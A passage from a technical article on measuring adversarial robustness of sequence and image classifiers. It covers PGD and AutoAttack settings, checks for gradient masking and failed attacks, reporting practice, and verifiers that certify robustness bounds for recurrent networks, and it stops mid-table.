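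| Model | PGD | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE RNN | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |

The attacks used 7 iterations, and PGD had a step size of 0.01, so it could move no pixel more than 0.07 from its starting value. The description of the test gives no ε, but if the attack started from the clean image, any ε above 0.07 would have given the same result. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, 0.07 is less than a quarter of the budget that Qi and colleagues used on the same digits. The 93.0% is therefore at best an upper bound on robust accuracy for a very small budget.

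The 54.1% under DeepFool doesn't show that PGD missed errors on nearly 39% of the images, because some of DeepFool's changes may be larger than 0.07. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as flat and moves the input just past the nearest one. It looks for a small change that causes an error, but doesn't limit that change to a fixed size. To compare the two attacks, an evaluator would record the size of each DeepFool change and count only the errors caused by changes within the same ε.

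The Lipschitz RNN came first in all three columns, but the order of the other two models varied. The antisymmetric network was almost 4 points behind the neural ODE network under PGD, almost 14 points ahead under L2 DeepFool and level with it under L∞ DeepFool. These results are reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the Lipschitz RNN was the most robust of the three. Its robust accuracy at any standard budget remains unknown.

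Later tests of the Lipschitz RNN used only the one-step method. With digits fed in one pixel at a time, its accuracy was 85.7% at a budget of 0.05 and 37.1% at 0.15. A version trained with noise in its hidden state scored 95.5% and 70.6% at the same budgets. The single step used the full budget, unlike the attack with seven steps of 0.01. But one step can overshoot, and training with noise may have changed how often that happens, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

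### Attack settings in 2025 and 2026

Ten steps are still in common use. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) calls PGD-10 a "standard and computationally stable choice" for measuring the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data, though it also reports results under AutoAttack. The PGD-10 gap is accurate only if the attack overestimates robust accuracy by the same amount on both sets. The overestimate can differ even between two checkpoints of one model. For Mega, it went from at least 14.7 points to at least 5.4.

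Attacks reported as AutoAttack can also be short. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ran the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack for 10 steps instead of the standard 100, with five restarts. Its targets included the language models GPT and Pythia, which it attacked on next-token prediction by perturbing the token embeddings.

That study argues that its attack scheme rules out gradient masking as the cause of its robustness gains. The argument has some merit for the image models, because the scheme included Square Attack, which uses no gradients. For the language models, the scheme omitted Square Attack, and the remaining attacks all need useful gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking. A report should therefore give the number of steps, the restarts and the attacks that ran, not just the name "AutoAttack".

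The CERN study on time series ran two attack tools and reported their results separately. Without running any new attacks, it could have counted a window as robust only if the window survived both tools. The resulting robust accuracy would have been no higher than the lower of the two separate figures.

### When few steps are enough

A short attack is enough when it succeeds, because an error counts no matter which step finds it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small network without adversarial training classified 0 of 10,000 images of clothing correctly after 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can't be negative, so the network's robust accuracy on that test set is exactly zero.

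Visual state-space models are a similar case and show why one step may be too few. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinary image models with a budget of 8/255. Under the one-step method, the smallest VMamba model, which scans an image patch by patch, kept 42.90% accuracy, while a comparable Swin transformer kept 28.86%. Malik and colleagues conclude that the smaller state-space models are more robust than Swin transformers. But under 20 steps of 2/255, the accuracy of nearly all the models fell to about zero. The one-step difference shows which models are harder to fool with a single step, but it is little evidence of robust accuracy at that budget.

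*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, used a mixture of one-step and PGD attacks for a similar reason. AutoAttack reduced nearly all of the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Most of the paper's conclusions about training methods held under both protocols. Two set-ups improved only under the weaker mixture, but those differences were not statistically significant. A strong attack with a smaller ε would be a better way to separate the models, because it still measures robustness to a defined set of changes.

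A few steps are also enough to reject a model. If an application requires 60% robust accuracy and the model scores 45% after ten steps, it has failed, barring sampling error, because a stronger attack could only lower the figure. A score of 75% after ten steps doesn't justify accepting the model, since a stronger attack could still bring it below 60%.

A single full-size step is also exact for models like the three-step model, where no gradient changes sign within the perturbation set. Adversarial training can bring an image network fairly close to this condition. For most recurrent models, nobody has shown that the condition holds, and a levelling loss curve isn't enough to show it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports an average loss that levelled off before step 20, but an average can look flat while the attack is still making progress on a few inputs. A plot of the number of surviving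 inputs against K shows those late failures.

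## Testing whether the attack failed

When PGD finds no error on an input, either the input is robust or the attack has failed. A few simple tests, most of them from work on defended image models, can often expose a failed attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, found that seven relied on making gradients unhelpful to an attacker, and described how such models behave under attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues collected many more warning signs in a checklist. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and note that some of the strongest defences they knew of didn't satisfy all of them.

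### Seven tests in order of cost

| Test | Expected result | What a violation suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy under attack with clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack is no higher | The perturbations help the model | Count errors on clean inputs, then try other losses and starting points |
| Plot the loss against the attack step | It mostly rises, then levels off | If flat from the start, a zero gradient; if falling, a wrong sign or steps that are too long | Inspect the gradient, try the logit margin or 64-bit numbers, shorten the steps |
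| Make ε very large | Accuracy falls to zero | A fault in the attack code or a useless gradient | Fix this before running anything else |
| Raise ε in stages | Accuracy never rises | Steps too short for the larger budgets, or a jagged loss | Scale α with ε and try several step sizes |
| Double K | Accuracy hardly changes | K was too small | Keep doubling |
| Add random restarts | Few new errors | The loss has many separate peaks | Add more restarts and try larger steps |
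| Run gradient-free and transferred attacks | Few errors that PGD missed | Gradient masking | Find out why PGD failed on those inputs |

Comparing accuracies and plotting the loss require no extra attack steps. The tests with larger budgets require a few more runs, but about a hundred inputs are enough. Gradient-free attacks can take thousands of forward passes per input.

These tests require each run's accuracy, measured separately at its final δ. The pseudocode given earlier also counts errors on clean inputs, so the accuracy it reports can never exceed clean accuracy and would hide a violation.

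A network in Gomes (2022), *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, fails two of the tests. Gomes trained it on one-step attacks against CIFAR10 images with a budget of 16/255. It classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, but 77.0% after a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 and 88.5% after one with 16/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The state-space models that scored over 99% under ten steps of PGD but far lower on clean images would also have failed the first test.

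### What a very large budget should do

Once ε covers the whole valid range, the attacker can turn any sequence into any other of the same length. Accuracy must then fall to zero, unless the model gives every sequence of that length the same label. A classifier that relies on the length of a recording can therefore keep some accuracy at any ε.

An ε of half the valid range is large enough for a useful check. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one label, so its robust accuracy on MNIST can't exceed 11.35%, the share of the most common digit. If the measured accuracy under attack is higher, the attack has failed.

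Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained an MNIST model for this budget. It scored 80% under the PGD settings used in training (25 steps of 0.05), 30% with 1,000 steps of 0.01, and between 14% and 20% with 2,000 steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Even that range is above the ceiling, so the strongest attack still missed errors. The original 25 steps could have crossed the whole perturbation set, so the travel rule alone would not have exposed the problem.

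A second model, trained for ε = 0.4, had about 90% accuracy at that budget, and none of the stronger attacks changed this significantly. This is better evidence of robustness, but there is no known upper limit on accuracy at ε = 0.4 to compare it with.

The same check works for sensor data. If readings can lie between −20 and 20, a budget of 20 lets the attacker set every reading to zero. If there are two equally common classes and all recordings have the same length, accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the attack failed.

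### More steps and restarts: the logit-pairing cases

The best-known failures of short attacks date from 2018, when Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several defences based on logits. One of these, adversarial logit pairing, trains a model to give similar logits to a clean image and an attacked version of it. They reported that a model trained this way had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255.

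In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started with the released evaluation code and found that raising K from 20 to 100 steps significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. The defence's developers acknowledged the result but said their own figure came from different models, which they had not released.

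In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also tested the variants that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of unrelated clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, with adversarially trained networks for comparison. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR10.

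| Model | Short PGD | Long PGD | Long PGD with restarts | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

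On MNIST, the short attack took 40 steps and the long one 200, with 10,000 restarts in the third column. On CIFAR10, the short attack took 10 steps and the long one 400, with 100 restarts in the third column. The long attacks also used larger steps, about 0.2 instead of 0.01 on MNIST, so the extra steps were not the only cause of the drop.

The adversarially trained MNIST network also lost seven percentage points of accuracy between the first attack and the strongest, so a small drop is normal, and the reported figure should be corrected. A drop from 70.6% to 5.0% means that the apparent robustness was almost entirely an artefact.

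Adversarial logit pairing gave mixed results. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, even without adversarial training. The accuracy of a released model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the MNIST result was real robustness or another case of a distorted loss.

Running 10,000 restarts on a long sequence takes too much compute for most evaluations, but the final losses of a few dozen runs can show whether restarts matter. Mosbach and colleagues plotted these losses for individual images and found cases where only rare starting points led to a successful attack. With ten classes, any loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have a higher one. With two classes, the threshold is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

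If the losses vary widely between runs, more restarts will probably find more errors. Tightly clustered losses are weaker evidence that more restarts won't help. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 50 runs have only a 5% chance of including a successful start, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs.

### Gradient-free and transferred attacks

An attacker with full access to the model can do anything an attacker without gradients can do. PGD should therefore succeed on nearly every input where a gradient-free attack succeeds.

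The gradient-free attack in the logit-pairing experiments was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of the two logit-based defences by 16 to 18 points more than the short PGD attack did, a clear sign of gradient masking. But accuracy under SPSA was still about ten times higher than under the strongest PGD attack, so SPSA gave a poor estimate of the defences' robustness.

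Carlini and colleagues also recommend transferred attacks. The evaluator trains a similar model without the defence, finds altered inputs that this substitute misclassifies with high confidence, and tries them on the target. For a recurrent target, a convolutional network trained on the same recordings is a sensible substitute, since its gradients don't pass through hundreds of state updates.

Random search is a simpler but slow test. If it finds errors that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs fixing. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred inputs. With 200,000 changes to each of 100 inputs, and sequences of 500 time steps, that comes to 10 billion state updates.

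Gradient-free attacks can also fail on some models. SPSA needs the model's probabilities, so it fails on a model that outputs only labels, and Carlini and colleagues report that gradient-free attacks generally do badly on models with random components. If a gradient-free attack finds no new errors in these cases, that is little evidence about whether PGD failed.

### Why passing is not proof

These tests detect only symptoms of failure, so an attack can fail and still pass all of them. If accuracy stays the same when K doubles, the attack may have converged, but it may also be cycling between the same few points or have a gradient of zero.

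Feature Scatter, a defence that Gomes tested on CIFAR10, shows that a model can pass three checks for a failed attack even when PGD overestimates its robustness. PGD without a budget reduced its accuracy to 0%, as it should. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 61.5%, also as expected. At 8/255, SPSA left accuracy at 67.0%, practically the same as PGD. But AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0% at that budget.

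A pass-or-fail test would miss how little accuracy fell, which was a clue that the attack had failed. When the budget doubled, Feature Scatter lost only 6 points and a related defence, Adversarial Interpolation, lost 3.5, while the nine other published defences in the comparison lost between 26 and 34. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation both scored 39.0% under AutoAttack, far below their PGD results.

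Gomes also proposes numerical measures that need less computation, such as the cosine similarity between the one-step perturbation and the PGD perturbation. A value of 1 means the two perturbations point in the same direction. Feature Scatter scored 0.48, and the nine other defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Undefended networks scored even lower than Feature Scatter, so the measure is useful only for models that appear robust. Its normal range also depends on the architecture, so recurrent networks would need their own reference values.

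PGD can overestimate robustness even when the model is sound. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) ran unusually thorough checks on a CIFAR10 network in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. Doubling K from 500 to 1,000 steps changed accuracy from 55.21% to 55.20%. With 50 steps, going from one restart to 1,000 lowered it from 55.30% to 54.55%. AutoAttack lowered it about three points further, to 51.48%. The most likely explanation is that the plain PGD runs all maximised the same loss, and finding some errors requires a different one.

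Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that five common warning signs are not a conclusive test for networks that add random noise during classification. Such a network may show none of the signs even when much of its apparent robustness comes from gradients that are unhelpful to the attack.

A more demanding test gives the attack a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) builds a new two-class problem on top of the classifier under test, so that adversarial examples always exist. An attack that doesn't find them is too weak to support any claim about the original classifier.

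The small model with a recurrent weight of 3 is a simple test case for attacks on sequence models. At 50 time steps, it has a known error that attack code will miss at any K if it starts from the clean input and uses 32-bit numbers. An evaluator can find out in a few seconds whether their code has this problem, before attacking a real model.

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated part of this testing in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They defined six indicators that detect failures from the attack's progress, matched them with fixes and tried them on more than 15 models. They also found two kinds of failure that affected many popular attack implementations.

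No automatic test can cover a new kind of model completely. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences. It searched each defence's paper and source code for reasons the original attack might have failed, then built new attacks around those reasons. For a recurrent model, the same review would cover the gates, padding, any rounding and how the model carries its state.

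### Loss curves and the step of first failure

A loss curve can reveal a broken attack, but it is a poor way to compare models. Durgule (2026) set out to show this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* by comparing two adversarially trained versions of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. One version was trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
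|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained with ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two models had similar average loss curves, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably separate robust models from weaker ones.

But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies differ by only about 2 points, so we would expect the curves to be similar. At ε = 0.2, PGD fooled the first model on about 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Each error implies a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the average loss would be roughly 0.6 or more, well above both published curves. Loss curves at ε = 0.2 might well have shown a difference between the two models.

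Durgule proposes that a better measure is the attack step at which the model first fails on each input. The undefended network failed on most inputs after one update, while the model trained with ε = 0.2 withstood all 20 updates on many inputs. This measure clearly separates the undefended network from the other two, but accuracy does too.

There is little evidence that it separates the two trained models, because these results also come from ε = 0.1. Judging from the accuracies, PGD fooled the two models on only about 15% and 11% of the images they had classified correctly, so most inputs never failed. The share of inputs that survive to the last step is also just the model's accuracy under that attack on the inputs it originally classified correctly.

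The step at which an input first fails also depends on the attack. In the three-step model, a smaller α delayed the first failure from step 3 to step 12. This measure is more useful for choosing K, which is too small if many inputs first fail in the last few steps. A plot used for this purpose must show survivors separately from inputs that first fail at the final step.

The study also measured how closely successive gradients agreed in direction. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 for the model trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the other. Durgule infers that strong robustness doesn't require consistent gradients. Gomes's work suggests instead that the low agreement may be a sign of gradient masking, in which case the 68.24% is too high. AutoAttack could help settle this, but the study used only PGD. It also tested only one small network on one dataset, so neither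 interpretation has much support yet.

### Tests for sequences

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that vanishing and exploding gradients in defended image models often come from a defence that runs a network repeatedly on its own output. Recurrent models repeat their computation by design, so they need a few extra tests.

**Plot the gradient and the perturbation by time step.** For each time step, average the size of the gradient over the test inputs and plot it on a logarithmic scale. Do the same for the final perturbation, but on a linear scale. If the recordings differ in length, count time steps backwards from the end of each one.

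On a log scale, a gradient that shrinks by a constant factor per time step appears as a straight line. If the line stops because the gradient has reached exactly zero, there may be a problem, especially if the perturbation there is still at its starting value. The evaluator should then change those early inputs directly, such as by adding and subtracting ε, and check whether the logits change. If they do, the model uses inputs that the attack can't reach; otherwise, the zero gradient may be harmless. The perturbation plot alone can look normal when gradients are tiny, because sign steps ignore the gradient's size.

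**Repeating the attack at shorter lengths** can reveal whether it failed. In the model with a recurrent weight of 3, PGD finds the error at 20 time steps but misses it at 50, although the 30 extra inputs are all zero. A success rate that falls as T grows may therefore mean that the attack is failing on longer inputs. With real recordings, the rate may also fall because a longer recording contains more evidence for the correct label. To check, the evaluator can apply the perturbation found on the short version to the full-length input, leaving the extra time steps unchanged. In the example, this flips the label at 50 steps too.

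A stricter version keeps each recording at full length and lets the attacker change only the last 10 time steps, then the last 20, then the last 40. Each perturbation set contains the previous one, so true robust accuracy can't rise. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack with more freedom has missed errors that a more restricted attack found. The same test with the first 10, 20 and 40 time steps is better at detecting vanished gradients.

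**Re-running saved adversarial inputs through the deployed pipeline.** This test checks for errors that aren't real, like those that disappeared in the CERN study, whereas the other tests check for errors that the attack missed. The evaluator saves each changed recording in the raw units and format that the deployed system accepts, reloads it, and checks its label, distance from the original, and valid range.

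The recordings should run through the model one at a time. In a batch, software pads each recording to the length of the longest, and a model that wrongly reads the padding may label a recording differently when it runs alone. Saving a recording can also remove the model's error if the file format rounds the readings.

### What to report

Re-implementing the defences for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times longer than evaluating them, according to Carlini and colleagues. This is also a practical reason for thorough reporting, and they recommend releasing the code, the exact model tested and a one-line command that classifies an input.

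Some papers fill in the checklist item by item. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) did so in a version revised after the checklist appeared. Under the item on giving a precise threat model, it states that the method doesn't use masked gradients, but readers need the numbers behind that conclusion.

The following table lists what someone would need to repeat an attack on a sequence classifier. The example, a recurrent network that detects faults from vibration recordings, is invented.

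| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, weights, numerical precision and starting state | GRU with 64 hidden units, released weights, 32-bit numbers, dropout off, state reset to zero for each recording |
| Test inputs and their lengths | 1,000 recordings drawn at random from the test set, 3 channels, 120 to 500 time steps |
| Perturbation set, with norm and unit | Each raw reading may change by up to 0.5 m/s² and must stay between −20 and 20 m/s²; padding is fixed |
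| What the attacker knows | The model and the complete recording |
| Preprocessing | Division by training-set standard deviations, included in the attacked model |
| Gradient | Backpropagation through all time steps, no substitutes |
| Loss, update and step size | Logit margin, sign steps, α = 0.125 m/s² |
| Steps, starting points and error checks | K = 100, one clean start and four uniform random starts, labels checked at every step |
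| Software and random seed | Library versions, attack code and seed 0 |
| Clean accuracy | 942 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy under the main attack | 613 of 1,000 |
| Other budgets, main attack | 801 correct at 0.25 m/s², 248 at 1 m/s², 0 at 40 m/s² |
| K doubled to 200, on the survivors | 611 remain |
| Twenty more random starts, on the survivors | 607 remain |
| Gradient-free search, 5,000 queries each, on the survivors | 604 remain |
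| Saved errors re-run in the deployed software | 336 of 338 recur |
| Attack-based robust accuracy | 606 of 1,000, or 60.6% ± 3.0 points |

The final count is 606 instead of 604 because two of the 338 errors disappeared when the recordings went through the deployed software. The margin of ± 3.0 points covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test recordings, not errors that all of these attacks missed.

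## Proving a lower bound on the robustness of recurrent networks

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the label. It is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 test inputs survive PGD, and a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, certifies 450 of them. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is then between 45% and 70%. The other 250 surviving inputs are undecided. Some may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, and others may be robust but too hard for the verifier to certify. The range can narrow if a stronger attack lowers the upper bound or a better verifier raises the lower bound.

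Running the verifier only on the inputs that survived PGD saves time, but also running it on a few that PGD broke is a useful test. If the verifier certifies one of those, either one of the programs has a bug or the two are using different perturbation sets.

### Interval propagation

The simplest verifiers replace every number in the model with a range. In the three-step model with input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, x_1 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and x_2 and x_3 lie between 0 and 0.2. A larger input or state always gives a larger next state, so the ends of each range give the ends of the next:

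- h_1 is between tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.100 and tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.291
- h_2 is between tanh(0.5 · 0.100 + 0) ≈ 0.050 and tanh(0.5 · 0.291 + 0.2) ≈ 0.333
- h_3 is between tanh(0.5 · 0.050 + 0) ≈ 0.025 and tanh(0.5 · 0.333 + 0.2) ≈ 0.351

Since h_3 is at least 0.025, the output stays positive for every permitted change. The bound is exact, because the permitted input (0.1, 0, 0) reaches it. With only one hidden unit, each input enters the calculation once, so all the worst values can occur together.

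Interval propagation can give a loose lower bound when several hidden units depend on the same input. Suppose two units a and b both compute tanh(x), with x between 0.1 and 0.3, and the score is a − b + 0.05. The true score is always 0.05. Interval propagation treats a and b as independent, so it allows a = 0.100 and b = 0.291 at the same time and gives a lower bound of −0.142. Real networks seldom contain identical units, but units that share only some of their inputs have the same effect, and each time step mixes the units again.

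*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) notes that interval bounds are optimal for the output of a network's first layer, because the inputs vary independently, but can be overly conservative for deeper layers. Every time step after the first in a recurrent network is a deeper layer, so its interval bounds can be overly conservative too.

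### Linear bounds

A linear bound keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. For x between 0.1 and 0.3,

0.958x + 0.0038 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.961x + 0.0052

If we use the lower line for a and the upper line for b, the score a − b + 0.05 is at least 0.0486 − 0.003x, or about 0.048. The x terms mostly cancel, and the proof succeeds because this bound is positive.

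For a recurrent network, the verifier first finds a range for the input to every activation and chooses lines that are valid over that range. It then works backwards from the final score, replacing each activation with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient. At the end only the inputs remain:

score ≥ c + Σ_t a_t · x_t − ε · Σ_t ‖a_t‖_q

Here x_t is the clean input at time step t, a_t is the list of coefficients the backward pass has collected for it, and c is a constant. The value of q is 1 if the change to each input value is capped, and 2 if each time step has an L2 budget. To prove that no allowed change alters the label, the verifier can apply this bound to the correct class's score minus each other class's score and check that every result is positive.

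The lines fit worst when an activation's input range crosses zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is exactly linear if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input runs from l < 0 to u > 0, a common choice is two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), which lie −l·u/(u − l) apart vertically. The gap is also wider there for tanh, because its curve is convex below zero and concave above it.

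These gaps accumulate across time steps. A gap at the first time step widens the possible range of the state, so the second time step needs looser lines, which widen the range again. The verifier can therefore fail to prove robustness on a long sequence even if the model is robust.

### POPQORN and PROVER

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) produced what they describe as the first guaranteed bounds for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. The gates in an LSTM multiply two varying quantities, as in σ(v) · tanh(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. A pair of lines can't enclose such a product, so POPQORN uses a pair of planes, which it finds by gradient descent.

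For each MNIST digit, they found the largest ε that POPQORN could certify and compared it with the size of the change in a successful attack. The attack was an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for a small harmful change without a fixed budget. These are the averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units and a cap on each pixel:

| Time steps | Certified ε | ε of the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
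| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The smallest harmful change lies between the certified ε and the size of the change the attack needed. The certified ε falls on longer sequences, which would be explained by the proof's bounds getting looser as the sequence grows. But the attack also needed larger changes on longer sequences, so it may have been getting weaker too.

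*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) introduced a faster verifier called PROVER. To find a lower plane, it samples points on the curved surface, solves a linear program for the plane that fits most closely beneath them, and lowers that plane enough to lie below the whole surface. The full version computes five candidate planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best proves the label.

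On ten digits, each split into seven slices, PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN did. For changes to the first slice, PROVER took 348 seconds per digit and POPQORN took 2,160. A version of PROVER with a single plane took 65 seconds. With ε = 0.01, the share of correctly classified digits that the full version certified fell from 91% at four time steps to 63% at seven.

PROVER can also include fixed preprocessing in the proof. For a classifier of spoken digits, Ryou and colleagues derived linear bounds for the squares and logarithms used to turn sound into frequency features. With these bounds, the single-plane version certified 70% of recordings against noise 80 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with only 20% when it used intervals for the squares and logarithms.

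Both groups generally certified smaller changes to early inputs than to late ones. Ko and colleagues, who studied digits recorded as pen strokes, suggest that late points matter less to the shape of the digit. Ryou and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to approximation error, since an error at the first time step passes through every later step. If Ryou and colleagues are right, a small certified ε is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to that input. In the three-step model, the first input actually matters least.

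### DeepPrism

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen et al., November 2025) presents DeepPrism, which chooses the upper and lower planes together. The two planes and the limits of the input ranges enclose a block with a sloping top and bottom. DeepPrism minimises a weighted combination of a measure of the block's surface area and the height at its centre, which determines its volume.

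The method was tested on LSTMs that read MNIST digits in four or seven slices. The table gives the number of digits certified out of 100 when each pixel could change by at most 0.012 and each bound used one plane.

| Time steps | Hidden units | LSTM layers | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
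| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, this budget is about three grey levels out of 255, or one twenty-fifth of the budget of 0.3 often used to attack the same digits.

The table makes DeepPrism's advantage look larger than it is, because PROVER normally combines several planes. When both verifiers combined several planes, Lin and colleagues found DeepPrism only slightly better. Extra planes helped some models much more than others. At ε = 0.020, dividing each region into 16 rectangles instead of two triangles raised the certified share from 18% to 64% for the two-layer model, but only from 21% to 23% for the matching one-layer model.

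On the seven-slice model, a version with extra planes certified 37 digits at ε = 0.011, fewer than the 53 that a single plane certified at the larger budget of 0.012. This is odd, because extra planes shouldn't make the bound worse if the optimisation works. The optimisation may have been incomplete, or the two results may come from different random samples of digits, since the margin of error on 53 out of 100 is about ±10 points.

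DeepPrism also certified 84% of film-review inputs when each coordinate of a word's embedding could change by up to 0.05, and 2% when the limit was 0.15. Unlike an attack on embeddings, such a proof gives a definite result for real text, because no replacement word whose embedding lies within the limit can change the label. However, if no word's embedding is that close, the guarantee covers no actual edits.

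### Splitting a neuron's range

In abstraction refinement, a verifier concentrates on the neurons that cause a proof to fail instead of looking for better planes everywhere. Lin and Hong applied this to individual neurons at individual time steps in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (June 2026).

In their invented example, the correct class's score is at least 0.18, but another class's score could be as high as 0.21, so the proof fails. At the first time step, the input to one neuron lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The verifier splits this range at zero and recomputes the bounds for each part.

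| Neuron's input | Correct class, at least | Other classes, at most | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 | no |
| 0 to 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 | yes |
| −0.04 to 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 | yes |

Every permitted sequence falls into one of the two parts, so the label is now proved. If the neuron is a ReLU, splitting makes it exactly linear in each part and removes a gap of 0.04 · 0.09 / 0.13 ≈ 0.028 between the lines that bound it. Splitting a tanh neuron only narrows the gap, and zero isn't always the best place to split.

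Each further split can double the number of cases. The method therefore estimates how much each neuron contributes to the score, keeps the top five candidates and splits the earliest ones first, because tighter bounds at early time steps help at every later step.

Lin and Hong tested plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on CIFAR10 images (8 to 32 time steps) and pen strokes (30 to 45 time steps). They also tested small LSTMs on MNIST (1 to 7 time steps). The L2 budget, ε, applied to each time step separately. For each of 50 inputs, they raised ε from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary linear bounds failed, then tried refinement at that ε.

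| Network and data | Time steps | Ordinary bounds failed | Refinement succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 64 units, CIFAR10 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
| ReLU, 64 units, CIFAR10 | 32 | 50 | 12 |
| Tanh, 64 units, CIFAR10 | 8 | 50 | 30 |
| Tanh, 64 units, CIFAR10 | 32 | 50 | 4 |
| ReLU, 64 units, pen strokes | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| ReLU, 64 units, pen strokes | 45 | 50 | 3 |
| LSTM, 8 units, MNIST | 2 | 49 | 38 |
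| LSTM, 8 units, MNIST | 7 | 50 | 15 |

These counts don't measure certified accuracy. The ε at which the ordinary bounds failed differs between inputs, and a success may raise the certified ε by only 0.001. Lin and Hong also kept inputs that the model had misclassified, so some of the proofs show that a wrong label is stable.

Neither of the two recent papers compares its certificates with PGD. DeepPrism left 47 of the 100 seven-slice digits uncertified, and the published results don't show how many of those can be misclassified within the perturbation budget. Running PGD on the same digits would have narrowed this down with little extra work.

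### What exact verification found that PGD had missed

For small image networks, Tjeng and colleagues closed the gap between the robustness bounds given by attacks and by proofs. Their method encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for whether each undetermined ReLU is on or off. Given enough time, the solver either finds an error or proves that none exists.

They verified four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to be robust at a different ε. The percentages include images that the network misclassified without any change.

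| ε | Errors that PGD found | All errors | Share of errors PGD missed |
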